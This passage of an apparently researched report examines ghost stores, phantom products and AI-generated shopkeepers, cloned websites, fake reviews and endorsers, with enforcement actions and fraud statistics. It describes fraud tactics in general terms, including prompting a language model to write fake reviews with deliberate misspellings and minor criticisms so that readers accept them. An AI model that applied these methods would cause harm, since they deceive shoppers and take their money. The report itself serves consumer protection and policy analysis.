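A closing-down story probably also helps the seller after the sale. Buyers don't expect a closed shop to answer the phone or exchange a jumper, and they aren't surprised when its website disappears.

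If buyers complain, the seller can haggle over the refund. Heather Harris paid £120 for what she thought were linen blouses from two sisters, Sylvia and Grace. She told Walsh that the shop offered her 15% back if she kept them, then 50%. She insisted on returning them and paid £27 in postage to China, but the parcel never cleared customs and came back to her five months later. Her bank eventually refunded her. Buyers have even less reason to return a cheaper order. A buyer who spent £27 to return the £34.95 cardigan would be only £7.95 better off after a full refund. Accepting 15% would give the buyer £5.24 with no effort or risk, and the seller would keep nearly £30.

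### What a generated shopkeeper adds

Sellers could invent shopkeepers without AI. The ASA's ruling on Luxelle-London describes a farewell signed by "Margaret and Edith" and a photo of a woman at a sewing machine, but does not mention AI. The Journal found that some of the supposed Irish shops it investigated used stock photographs from other websites to depict their "owners".

A reverse image search may find the woman in a stolen photograph on a dentist's website, and the seller usually has only a few pictures of her, none of them in the shop. An image generator can show one invented person behind the counter, at the workbench and in a farewell portrait, with no earlier original for a search to find, and it can also make the props. The ASA's ruling on Henry's Boots describes a cobbler whose pictures appeared to be AI-generated, with a fictitious newspaper front page announcing "Henry's final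 farewell". Another shop, Marlow York, showed its name above a traditional shopfront inside York's city walls.

Lee advised BBC readers to look for pictures of the owner in different settings, including real places they could identify. Newer image tools make this advice less useful, but many sellers don't bother to keep their characters consistent. In 2026, Which? found seven social media accounts with apparently AI-generated artisans. On one, the maker was a young boy selling cardigans in some videos and a man selling inflatables in others. Both products were for sale on the same website. Changing the face costs almost nothing, so sellers can test different shopkeepers as they would slogans.

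Buyers can often still detect an invented shop by checking the pictures of its goods. IDEX Online's *Jewelry Buyers Duped by AI Scam Website* reports on Seren Cardiff, a supposed Welsh boutique that took payment in a closing-down sale and sent nothing. One customer ran its pictures through an image search and found that they came from other websites. It therefore makes sense to search for a shop's product pictures before looking up its owner.

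### Building the rest of the shop

A ghost store also needs product pages, a checkout, a returns policy and an "About us" page. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software creates online shops from templates, provides much of this, and honest shops use it too. All 95 of The Journal's fake Irish shops used Shopify, as did 11 of Walsh's 20. The seller then adds names, pictures and a family history, which AI can generate. These investigations found AI mostly in the pictures and contain little evidence about who or what wrote the code.

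AI website builders can produce a whole site from a written request. One of them, Vercel's v0, can also rebuild the layout of an existing site if the user pastes in its address. *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (Malwarebytes, 2026) describes a copy of Malwarebytes' own website with a v0 tag still in the code. The fake site took payments through PayPal and hid the merchant's name on the confirmation screen. Its operator had been using Malwarebytes' branding since 2022, so the AI builder improved an existing impersonation.

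The largest count comes from another security firm, Netcraft, which said in 2025 that it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites imitating almost 200 brands (McCarty Carino, 2026). McCarty Carino, a radio reporter, nearly bought hair products from a fake shop herself. A sponsored link at the top of her Google results led to an imitation of the Italian brand Davines, and just before paying she noticed that the address was davineas.com. Netcraft looks for traces that AI coding tools leave behind, such as to-do lists and emojis in the code. Honest programmers use the same tools, so these traces are evidence that a site was made with AI but not that it is fraudulent. A careful fraudster can also delete them.

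Much of the evidence on AI-built sites concerns copies of known brands and phishing pages, which imitate a login screen to steal passwords. Neither Netcraft's figure nor Malwarebytes' example is about invented shops. Malwarebytes cites an analysis of AI-assisted phishing in which about 40% of the observed abuse involved website generators, but that share can't be applied to ghost stores. It also mentions about 19,000 domains that imitated big retailers before the 2025 shopping season. Nearly 3,000 already hosted phishing pages or fraudulent shops, but Malwarebytes doesn't say how many of those were shops or how many were AI-built.

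Security firms look for copies because a company whose brand is copied wants the site gone and may pay someone to find it. An invented shop like Mabel & Daisy has no such company behind it, so ghost stores may be underrepresented in this data. However, an AI builder probably saves a ghost store less than it saves a brand copyist, because a template shop was already cheap and, as with the heated robes, the seller's main cost is advertising. A builder may be less likely to refuse the ghost store's request, though, because a family boutique's website involves no famous name.

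### Warnings, rulings and new names

The ACCC issued public warning notices on 3 July 2025 about four sites called Everly Melbourne, Willow & Grace Adelaide, Sophie & Claire and Double Bay Boutique, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission issued public warning notices regarding ghost stores*. The ACCC alleges that their operators were overseas, were not about to close, and sent low-quality goods. It had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers since the start of the year. These notices warn shoppers but do not punish the seller. The ACCC can issue one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the law, and is satisfied that someone has suffered or is likely to suffer from the breach and that a warning is in the public interest.

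The ACCC also asked Meta and Shopify to act against ghost store operators. Both replied, but the ACCC declined to release the letters because the companies objected, according to Jeweller's *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers*. Jeweller's *Consumer watchdog issues new warning about ghost stores* reports that Meta has called ghost stores an "adversarial space" in which operators keep changing tactics.

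In Britain, the ASA ruled against Henry's Boots, Luxelle-London and, in September 2025, Marble Muse. Marble Muse had a London address that appeared to be a home on a housing estate, and returns went to a warehouse in Asia. None of the three answered the ASA's letters. The ASA told them not to run the advertisements again and passed all three to a compliance team. It cannot fine anyone, but it can get advertisements removed quickly. The ASA's *A year in scams* counts 169 alerts to platforms about scam advertisements of all kinds in 2025, and platforms confirmed removal within the 48-hour target 96% of the time.

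Most of the shops that Which? named later changed their name or lost some or all of their online presence. Hudson Grace became Hudson Claye. Of the others Walsh had tried to buy from, Ivy Luna replied, and the rest either didn't answer or no longer existed. Avery & Rose had posted more than 2,500 sponsored advertisements on Meta's platforms since July 2025, compared with 170 for a genuine boutique in the same period. Its website apparently disappeared, but its Facebook page remained. Which?'s *Shoppers lured in by bogus fashion boutique* describes Thompson Oxford, which claimed "more than 30 years" of service but had a month-old website. The website stayed up after Which? reported the shop to Meta, but its hundred or more advertisements disappeared, though the seller may have removed them.

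When Which? reported the seven artisan accounts, TikTok removed the ones it hosted, Meta said it was investigating, and YouTube labeled some of the videos as AI-generated. The label is accurate, but a viewer could still believe that a real boy makes the mugs and used AI to make the video.

A ghost store consists of a website, a social media page, a payment account and a supplier, and if one is lost, its owner can keep using the others. ÖIAT reported the page of a supposed Salzburg fashion shop to Meta in February 2025, and Meta removed it. Nine new versions soon appeared, all linking to the same website, and they were still advertising at the end of May. In September 2024, the address mohony-dublin.com belonged to a supposed Dublin shop. By the following August, it led to a boutique supposedly in Gdynia, Poland.

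## Generated reviews and invented customers

C'est La Vie and Mabel & Daisy each had hundreds of one-star reviews on Trustpilot, a website where customers rate businesses. A seller who wants to drown out such warnings, or who has no customers yet, can post reviews from invented customers.

Online shoppers cannot inspect a coat before ordering it, but reviews let them learn from earlier buyers whether it matched its picture. Suppose ten buyers of the $60 coat each leave one star. If the seller adds 90 invented five-star reviews, the average rises from 1 to 4.6, and the ten honest reviews become hard to find.

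Ninety reviews written by hand tend to leave traces. Hired writers reuse their own sentences, so a search may find the same odd phrase under an unrelated product, and people writing in a foreign language make mistakes that native speakers notice. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write 90 different reviews in fluent English and will add spelling mistakes on request. If the seller pastes in the product description, the reviews can mention the coat's lining and pockets.

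### A test of readers and models

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether anyone can still tell generated reviews from real ones. They first measured what ordinary reviews look like, using 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and a second sample of 5,000 balanced by star rating. The average review in the first sample had 30 words, and more than half contained a misspelling.

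The researchers turned these measurements into instructions for o1, an OpenAI model. They told it to write in a casual tone, make about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and occasionally include a memory to suggest that the writer had really used the product. They also gave it each product's title, description and price, then mixed 25 of its reviews with 25 of the Amazon ones.

In the first study, 288 British adults, recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, judged all 50 reviews one at a time, with the product information alongside. They knew the task was to tell human writing from AI writing. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They called 65.8% of the real reviews real, but also 64.2% of the generated ones, so their answers barely distinguished the two.

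The participants' average confidence was about 67%, and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Experience with AI tools didn't help either, though younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose gradually over the first 35 reviews and then leveled off at about 51.5%. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn.

The second study gave the same 50 reviews to seven models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, three times each. No model was right more than half the time, and Grok-3 labeled every review real. Together the models identified 9% of the generated reviews, compared with 36% for people, although the models' average confidence was higher, at 86%. The model o1 had written the generated reviews, but it identified only one in 75 attempts.

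The third study looked for features that made a review hard to judge. For people, the strongest was the star rating. They caught generated reviews more easily when the rating was higher (a correlation of 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1), but had more trouble recognizing real reviews as real (−0.72). Both results follow from people's distrust of praise, which leads them to reject some honest five-star reviews and believe invented complaints. The models relied more on length and tended to accept longer reviews as real. These correlations are based on only 25 generated and 25 real reviews.

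Distrust of praise limits what a seller gains from fake positive reviews and helps anyone trying to damage a competitor with fake complaints. A careful seller can get around this distrust by including minor criticisms, which the researchers' instructions asked for in four-star reviews.

The study has several limits. One model wrote all the fakes, under one set of instructions, for one category of goods. The seven judges were general chatbots answering a plain question, and software trained to detect fakes may do better. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a specially trained model caught fakes that people missed, and later work suggesting such detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar model. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Fakes from newer models are probably no easier for readers to spot, but newer models may be better judges.

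In the study, "real" means only that a person wrote the review. If the Amazon sample included a review by someone paid to praise a product they never owned, calling it real would have counted as correct. The judges also saw each review alone, but much of the remaining evidence is in the reviewer's other reviews and purchase records.

### The account behind the review

A generated review still has to be posted from an account, and a convincing account is harder to fake than convincing text. Amazon says its software checks a reviewer's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history before a review appears. Ninety well-written reviews would still look suspicious if they came from 90 accounts that all signed in from the same place.

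Outsiders can see some of these patterns too. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed any other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot already had an alert on the business for misleading behavior, but the score remained that high. Such evidence therefore helps only if the platform acts on it. It can also mislead, because a small honest shop that emails its customers to ask for reviews will attract many first-time reviewers.

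Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. A seller could then no longer generate 90 customers for free, since each one would have to place an order, but could still pay real customers for reviews. According to the FTC, the supplement maker TruHeight got some of its reviews by offering people a free product or a discount for writing a five-star review. Such reviewers may well have proof of purchase.

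The owner of a ghost store decides which reviews appear on the store's own website, and no platform compares the accounts behind them. A buyer is better off looking for the shop on a review site that the seller does not run.

The companies that do check accounts publish large totals. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. For 2025 it says only "hundreds of millions". Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them with automated tools, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. That was roughly 7% of the 61 million reviews posted that year, a total given in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. In 2025 Trustpilot removed 7.8 million, 91% of which it detected automatically, according to BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*.

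That is a 73% increase in a year, which could mean that there were more fakes or that Trustpilot found more of them. The totals leave out fakes the companies missed and include any honest reviews removed by mistake. They also come from companies with an interest in looking vigilant. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading customers about how its services worked and for failing to verify that reviews were authentic.

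### Generated reviews can be honest

Trustpilot's and Amazon's totals count fake reviews, whether a person or a model wrote them. Estimates of AI-written reviews can include genuine ones, because a buyer may use a model to describe a real experience. Someone who writes poorly in English might type "robe thin, seam split, no refund" and ask a model to turn that into a paragraph. Meng and colleagues point out that such tools may help people express an authentic opinion more effectively.

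| | Honest | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A buyer complains about a thin robe | An employee poses as a happy customer |
| **A model wrote it** | A buyer has a model tidy up the same complaint | A seller generates 90 happy customers |

AI-writing detectors are designed to separate the rows of this table, but the legal distinction is between the columns. An honest buyer's review can end up in the wrong column by accident if the model adds something that didn't happen, such as that the robe "kept me warm all winter", and the buyer posts it without checking.

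The clearest estimate of AI-written reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports that Pangram's software flagged 909 of nearly 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products. Many of the flagged reviews had five stars and Amazon's "verified purchase" mark, according to the company's article in Retail TouchPoints. Sellers may have bought these reviews, or ordinary customers may have used ChatGPT to write them.

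The 3% figure depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, about 300 of the 909 flagged reviews would be mistakes. Such mistakes are more likely with short reviews, which give the detector little text to analyze. The sample also covers only the front-page reviews of best sellers, whereas a phantom product is more likely to be a new, obscure listing. Pangram's article describes AI-generated reviews as illegal under federal law, which is too broad, since the law does not forbid an honest buyer from using AI to tidy up a complaint.

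Other figures are higher but don't separate AI-generated reviews from human-written fakes. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake and that most of the fakes were positive. PYMNTS's *TikTok Shop Bans AI Voices From Livestreams* repeats a figure of 30% from Capital One for reviews that are "fake or inauthentic", but doesn't explain how it was calculated. Neither figure can be combined with Pangram's to work out how many fake reviews AI models wrote.

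### Synthetic endorsers

Sellers can also invent customers on video. Avatar services let a user pick a face, type a script and receive a clip of a generated presenter speaking it. A company might use such a clip to present a product guide in several languages, but a script that begins "I've had this robe for a month" turns the presenter into a synthetic endorser. The AI-generated "doctors" in the supplement lawsuit claim expertise as well as experience, which may make them more persuasive than a happy customer.

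Fake celebrity endorsements exploit the trust people already have in the celebrity. In January 2024, advertisements on Facebook used a copy of Taylor Swift's voice to offer free Le Creuset cookware to people who paid for shipping. Neither Swift nor Le Creuset was involved. An invented customer is often harder to expose than a copied celebrity, because there is no real person to deny the endorsement or complain about it.

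TikTok Shop has restricted synthetic sellers, according to PYMNTS. In promotional livestreams, hosts must speak or sign everything in real time, which rules out generated voices and recordings. Animated figures may not cover more than half the screen. Recorded videos that link to a product must show the creator's face alongside the physical item, in a real place. Sellers who break these rules can lose commission, videos or their account.

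The livestream rule helps buyers because a live host can turn the robe inside out when a viewer asks. The rule for recorded videos would exclude all phantom products if TikTok could enforce it, since their sellers have no physical item to hold. But a generator can show an invented person holding a robe that doesn't exist, so enforcement depends on detecting generated videos.

TikTok also offers advertisers a set of AI tools called Symphony, which now includes a video generator from its parent company, ByteDance, so an AI-generated presenter barred from a livestream may still be acceptable in a paid advertisement. Sellers have a commercial reason to hide that a presenter is AI-generated. In a survey by the research firm EMARKETER, cited by PYMNTS, 31% of consumers said that noticing AI-generated content in a brand's marketing made them trust the brand less, and 7% said it made them trust the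 brand more.

### The American rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule against reviews by invented people took effect on October 21, 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule's central provision also covers reviews that materially misrepresent a real reviewer's experience, and it prohibits writing, creating, selling, buying or spreading either kind. A star rating with no text counts as a review, and the rule applies to testimonials from celebrities as well as ordinary customers.

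The other provisions cover ways of distorting reviews that do not necessarily require invented customers. A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or let managers and employees post reviews without clearly disclosing their connection to it. It may not present a review site it controls as independent, use groundless legal threats to suppress criticism, or claim that the reviews it displays are complete when it has held back the bad ones. It also may not buy fake followers or views.

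Much of this was already unlawful as deceptive advertising. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court and seek a civil penalty, currently up to $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each review as a separate violation, a shop with reviews from 90 invented customers could in theory owe almost $4.8 million.

Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case was mainly about false claims about how much customers could earn. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on December 22. Around the same time, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce reviews.

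The first case about a product sold with fake reviews came in April 2026, against TruHeight, which marketed its supplements as making children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that the company used paid five-star reviews, reviews written by employees and vendors, and bot-run social media profiles posing as real users. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals must pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.

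In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. According to National Law Review, the complaint alleges that the company advertised fictitious local repair businesses across the country and gave them fake five-star reviews. The alleged scheme resembles a ghost store, but for repairs instead of clothing. This case and the TruHeight case show that the rule can apply to invented businesses and customers, but neither appears to depend on AI-written reviews. The FTC attributes TruHeight's reviews to employees, vendors and rewarded customers.

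In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled shoppers about delivery times, the origin of its cotton and its product reviews, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Shein did not admit liability. The order forbids it from suppressing negative reviews, a practice that can make customers seem uniformly satisfied even when all the published reviews are from real people.

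## How much of this fraud there is and how much of it uses AI

No authority counts phantom products or ghost stores separately. The available totals come from buyers' complaints, opinion polls, security companies, forecasts, and leaked documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Most cover far more than the sale of goods, and few show whether the seller used AI.

### What buyers report

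The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database is the largest American collection of complaints. It takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The BBB is one of those sources, so adding its count to the FTC's would count some buyers twice.

Online shopping accounts for little of the $15.9 billion. In 2024, the FTC's online-shopping category accounted for $434 million, about 3.5% of the $12.5 billion in total fraud losses that people reported that year. An FTC official attributed part of the 2025 rise to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, far more than a shopper would lose by ordering an item such as a heated robe.

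The shopping category has not grown in step with the total. *About a third of Americans say they've had an online shopping scam* (Leppert, 2025), a Pew Research Center analysis, lists the FTC's yearly counts: 434,002 reports in 2020 and 462,949 in 2021. The number fell to 368,419 in 2022, the year image generators and ChatGPT reached the public, and had recovered only to 387,398 by 2024. That is 16% below the 2021 peak, although the pandemic probably inflated the peak. The category is also a loose fit for the subject, because it includes late deliveries, undisclosed costs and refusals to honor a guarantee, any of which an honest but badly run shop can cause. Its definition doesn't mention goods that arrive and are worse than advertised.

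The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) more directly covers the kind of sale at issue here. Reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is somewhat low because the agency collected no reports during that year's government shutdown. More than 40% of the people who lost money this way had ordered something they saw in an advertisement. Most of them received nothing. Others received counterfeits or items very different from those pictured, often from China and with return postage too high to be worth paying. More than half of the $2.1 billion went to investment scams, so the number of victims is a better guide to shopping fraud than the amount lost.

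Shopping fraud made up 45% of social media fraud reports in 2021, according to MediaPost's *FTC: Social Media Scams Tripled In 2021*, and a nearly identical 44% in the first half of 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Consumers report losing $2.7 billion to social media scams since 2021*. Losses to social media fraud tripled between 2020 and 2021, before fraudsters had generative AI tools.

The BBB's figures describe a typical loss better. The BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) covers more than 146,000 reports, of which 28.4% concerned online purchases. Nearly nine in ten of those buyers lost money, and the median loss was $68. Clothing was the most common product in the reports on online purchases and counterfeits, with 6,426 mentions, followed by pets with 3,145.

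By contrast, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 56,478 complaints of "non-payment/non-delivery" with losses of $503 million, an average of about $8,900. People who lose $50 rarely report it to the FBI. The category also includes sellers who shipped goods and were never paid. Losses rose from $310 million in 2023 to $785 million in 2024, then fell to $503 million in 2025, while the number of complaints stayed between 49,000 and 57,000, so a few very large cases probably account for much of the total.

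All of these counts miss most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In an April 2025 Pew survey of 9,397 American adults, 36% said they had at some time bought an item online that never arrived or was counterfeit, and had not received a refund. For 12%, this had happened within the past year. That would be roughly 32 million adults, about 80 times the number of reports the FTC received in 2024.

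Two rough calculations estimate the annual loss in the United States. If the FTC's $434 million is 4.8% of the true figure, the total is about $9 billion. This is probably too high, because people who don't complain tend to have lost less. If each of Pew's 32 million people lost the BBB's median of $68, the total is about $2.2 billion. That could be too low, because some people lost money more than once and the average loss is higher than the median. It could also be too high, because Pew's figure includes people whose parcels honest shops lost and wouldn't refund. A reasonable guess is a few billion dollars a year for all undelivered and counterfeit goods, with or without AI.

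### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. It tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but few of them were about goods.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Share that mention AI | Losses | Share of losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 56,478 | 1.1% | $503 million | 0.7% |
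| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Investment | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

The 1.1% in the first row represents 609 complaints, with losses of $3.7 million. It may be a little low even as a count of mentions, because the FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 tagged complaints.

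The number of complaints that mention AI is close to useless for estimating how much non-delivery fraud uses it. A buyer whose order never came can complain about the dead website and the missing parcel, and may never have wondered how the seller made the video. An investor who watched a celebrity recommend a trading platform, and later learned that the celebrity never did, has much more reason to mention AI. The number could also be too high, because a buyer might mention AI only to complain about the shop's unhelpful chatbot.

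The FBI compares the $632 million in investment losses from complaints that mention AI with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and says the gap demonstrates that many victims don't realize AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

The BBB's count has the same weakness. *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports that the BBB received 1,855 scam reports mentioning AI in 2025 and 4,312 so far in 2026. Both numbers cover every kind of scam. For its 2025 report, the BBB Institute searched complaints for AI-related keywords, and it warns that this method picks up mentions of chatbots and robocalls but misses AI that victims didn't notice. Some matches were employment scams in which the supposed job was to train an AI system. The institute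 also says that growth in these references may reflect more use of AI, more public talk about AI, or both.

Mentions of AI rose 132%, from 1,855 in 2025 to 4,312 in 2026 with a few weeks of the year left, but complaints of all kinds have also been growing. The BBB's tracker received 146,000 reports in 2025, up 80% from 81,000 in 2024, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. Mentions of AI were therefore 1.3% of the 2025 total. If total reports grew by another 80% in 2026, to about 263,000, the 4,312 mentions so far would be 1.6%. On that assumption, the share mentioning AI has grown by about 30%.

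### What people tell pollsters

The most quoted survey figure of the 2026 shopping season is that AI-generated advertisements have duped 43% of Americans. It comes from an AFP story about fake Christmas gifts, which attributes it only to "an October 2026 shopping survey" and doesn't give the pollster, the sample or the question.

Other reports from that month describe what may be the same survey in weaker terms. *43% американцев столкнулись с вводящей в заблуждение рекламой с ИИ* (Sostav, 2026), an article in the Russian advertising trade press, reports in its headline that 43% of Americans *encountered* misleading AI advertising. *AI Advertising Distrust* (Albinger, 2026), a Fox radio item from the previous day, describes a new survey finding that AI makes some Americans question whether the products they see are real. Someone who spots a fake robe and scrolls past has encountered misleading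 advertising, and may have begun to doubt other products, but has not been duped. The 43% figure is also easy to confuse with one in *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), which reports that 43% of voters said AI had fooled them in *political* advertisements.

Pew's results suggest that "duped" doesn't mean "lost money". In April 2025, only 36% of American adults had ever bought an item online that was counterfeit or never arrived and not received a refund, whether or not AI was involved. For 43% to have lost money to AI-generated advertisements alone by October 2026, the problem would have had to grow enormously in 18 months. The 43% more likely includes people who believed an advertisement for a while but bought nothing, or who bought something disappointing. Until someone publishes the wording of the question, the figure should not be used as a count of victims.

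A survey by Malwarebytes, which sells security software, has a more basic problem. Half of its 1,500 respondents in the United States and four European countries said they had met an AI-driven scam in the past year, but 85% said they could no longer tell what was real from what was AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026). If the 85% are right, they can't know how many of the scams they met used AI. The study of reviews by Meng and colleagues suggests that the other 15% can't be sure either, because its participants were confident and wrong about half the time.

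Surveys are better at showing how common AI advertising has become. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79% of respondents had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. Respondents presumably mistook some handmade advertisements for AI and missed others that did use it. Still, so many honest companies use these tools that dishonest ones very likely do too.

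### Security companies and forecasts

Security companies count the threats that their own products encounter. Faisal reports that Gen, which makes Norton antivirus software, found fake-shop activity up 129% this holiday season, but doesn't give the starting point. "Activity" could mean the number of shops, the number of visits Norton blocked or the number of customers who made those visits. Any of these would also rise if Gen gained customers or improved its detection.

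Faisal also cites a figure from Scamwise, a scam-detection site, that 74% of fake shops now use AI-generated text, images, product descriptions or reviews. If the figure is accurate, AI is already routine among fake shops. But a shop with stolen photographs and one ChatGPT product description might count, and the article doesn't explain how Scamwise recognized generated text, which software can't do reliably.

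There is also no equivalent figure for honest shops. Suppose one shop in a hundred is fake, and 60% of honest shops use AI in some form. A buyer who learns that a shop uses AI should then raise their estimate of the chance that it is fake from 1% to about 1.2%. Even if nearly all fraudsters used AI, a buyer or platform could learn almost nothing from a shop's use of it if most honest shops used it too.

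According to Faisal, researchers also found more than 10,000 domains impersonating 166 fashion brands, of which 1,549 were still live in early November. The number of open shops can therefore be much smaller than the number of domains, and one operator may own many. Like Netcraft's count of 100,000 AI-generated sites, this count covers copies of known brands and leaves out ghost stores.

Forecasts are even less specific to the sale of goods. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, and gave the growth rate as 32% a year. The prediction covers all kinds of fraud, and Deloitte wrote it mainly for banks. At 32% a year, losses in 2025 would have been about $21.4 billion, close to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because complaints that mention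 AI accounted for only $0.9 billion of the FBI's total and losses were already growing quickly before 2023.

Advocates sometimes scale up the FBI's total to account for victims who never complained. *The Scam Economy*, a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, multiplies it by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. The federation's $6.3 billion estimate for the AI-enabled part is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same number. A single multiplier is a poor fit for fraud involving goods, because someone who lost $68 is much less likely to complain than someone who lost $5,000. It also doesn't account for victims who complained without noticing the AI.

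### Meta's internal estimates

Platforms can see all the advertisements they run, including those that nobody complains about. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

The category includes fraudulent online shops, investment schemes, illegal casinos and banned medical products, and Reuters gave no separate figure for shops. Meta's spokesman said the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but the company did not supply a better number. The criticism may well be correct, since software that flags suspicious advertisers will also flag some honest ones. However, Meta's staff produced the estimate for internal use and had no reason to exaggerate the problem to the public, and even half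 of 10.1% would be about $8 billion.

According to another document, people saw "higher-risk" scam advertisements, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. One successful robe video could account for millions of these views. Meta had about 3.35 billion daily users at the end of 2024, which works out at four or five views per person per day. Evans may not have been unusual in seeing the same robe on three platforms before buying it.

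Meta's revenue from fraudsters is what they spent on its ads, and they must take more than that from buyers to stay in business. The robe seller in the earlier invented example spent $22,000 on advertising to take $50,000 in orders. If real sellers of phantom products had similar costs, they would take about $2.3 billion from buyers worldwide for every $1 billion they paid Meta. The documents don't show how much these sellers paid Meta.

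Meta's staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. In the FTC's data, about 28% of people who reported losing money in 2025 and named a contact method said the scam began on social media. Meta's three apps accounted for roughly 70% of the money lost to those scams, according to the platform totals in Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). If reports were divided among platforms in the same way as the money, about a fifth of scams would have begun on Meta's platforms. The two estimates can both be right, because a scam that begins with a text message and continues on WhatsApp involves Meta without starting there.

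In a December 2025 follow-up based on documents about China, Reuters reported that about 19% of Meta's 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. This figure may not include ads for goods shipped from China, because the advertiser may be somewhere else, as with many of the fake Irish shops The Journal reported on.

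These estimates are the best evidence of how much fraudulent advertising there is, but none of them separates advertisements made with AI from the rest.

### Whether AI has increased the total

The simplest argument for AI's role is about timing. Winters (2026), in written testimony to a U.S. Senate committee, claims that scam losses have "absolutely exploded since Generative AI became commercially available", which he dates to the end of 2023. The FBI's totals partly support this. Losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, the largest yearly increases in dollars since 2020. But losses grew faster in percentage terms in 2021 (64%) and 2022 (49%) than in 2024 (33%) and 2025 (26%). The totals also consist mostly of losses to investment schemes and other frauds that involve no goods.

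A better argument for goods would start from what AI changes for the seller. It needs four premises.

- **Sellers of phantom products use AI widely.** This is very likely true. The documented cases are numerous, and the tools are cheap and common in honest advertising. Only the proportion is unknown.
- **AI lets them make advertisements that they could not otherwise afford or make at all.** This holds for the amethyst mug and the robe videos, but hardly for the Jo Malone calendar, which already had real photographs to copy.
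- **The savings lead to more fraud.** They would do so if the cost of filming was keeping people out of the business. It is less clear if the real obstacles are advertising money, payment accounts and platform bans. Platforms also sell advertising by auction, so if cheaper videos make robe fraud more profitable, rival sellers can bid more for the same viewers, and part of the saving ends up with the platform.
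- **The extra advertisements take money from people who would not have lost it anyway.** A shopper with $50 for a Christmas present might have fallen for a fake calendar instead of a fake robe. Shoppers may also grow warier as they see more fakes.

The argument depends most on its last two premises, which have the least evidence. In the BBB's data, the median loss in reports about online purchases fell from $75 to $68 in a year, a small sign of wariness among shoppers. But the share of these reports that involved a loss rose slightly, from 87.5% to 89.3%, and people who avoided a fake shop have little reason to report it.

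Three other explanations could account for a rise in reported fraud without AI adding any. One is that people have become more likely to report it, which the 2025 figures from the BBB and the FBI suggest. The BBB's totals imply that its online-purchase reports rose from about 24,500 to about 41,500, or 69%, while the FBI's non-delivery complaints rose by 14%. The two categories are not identical, but both come mostly from shoppers in the same country, so much of the difference is probably due to changes in who files reports and where.

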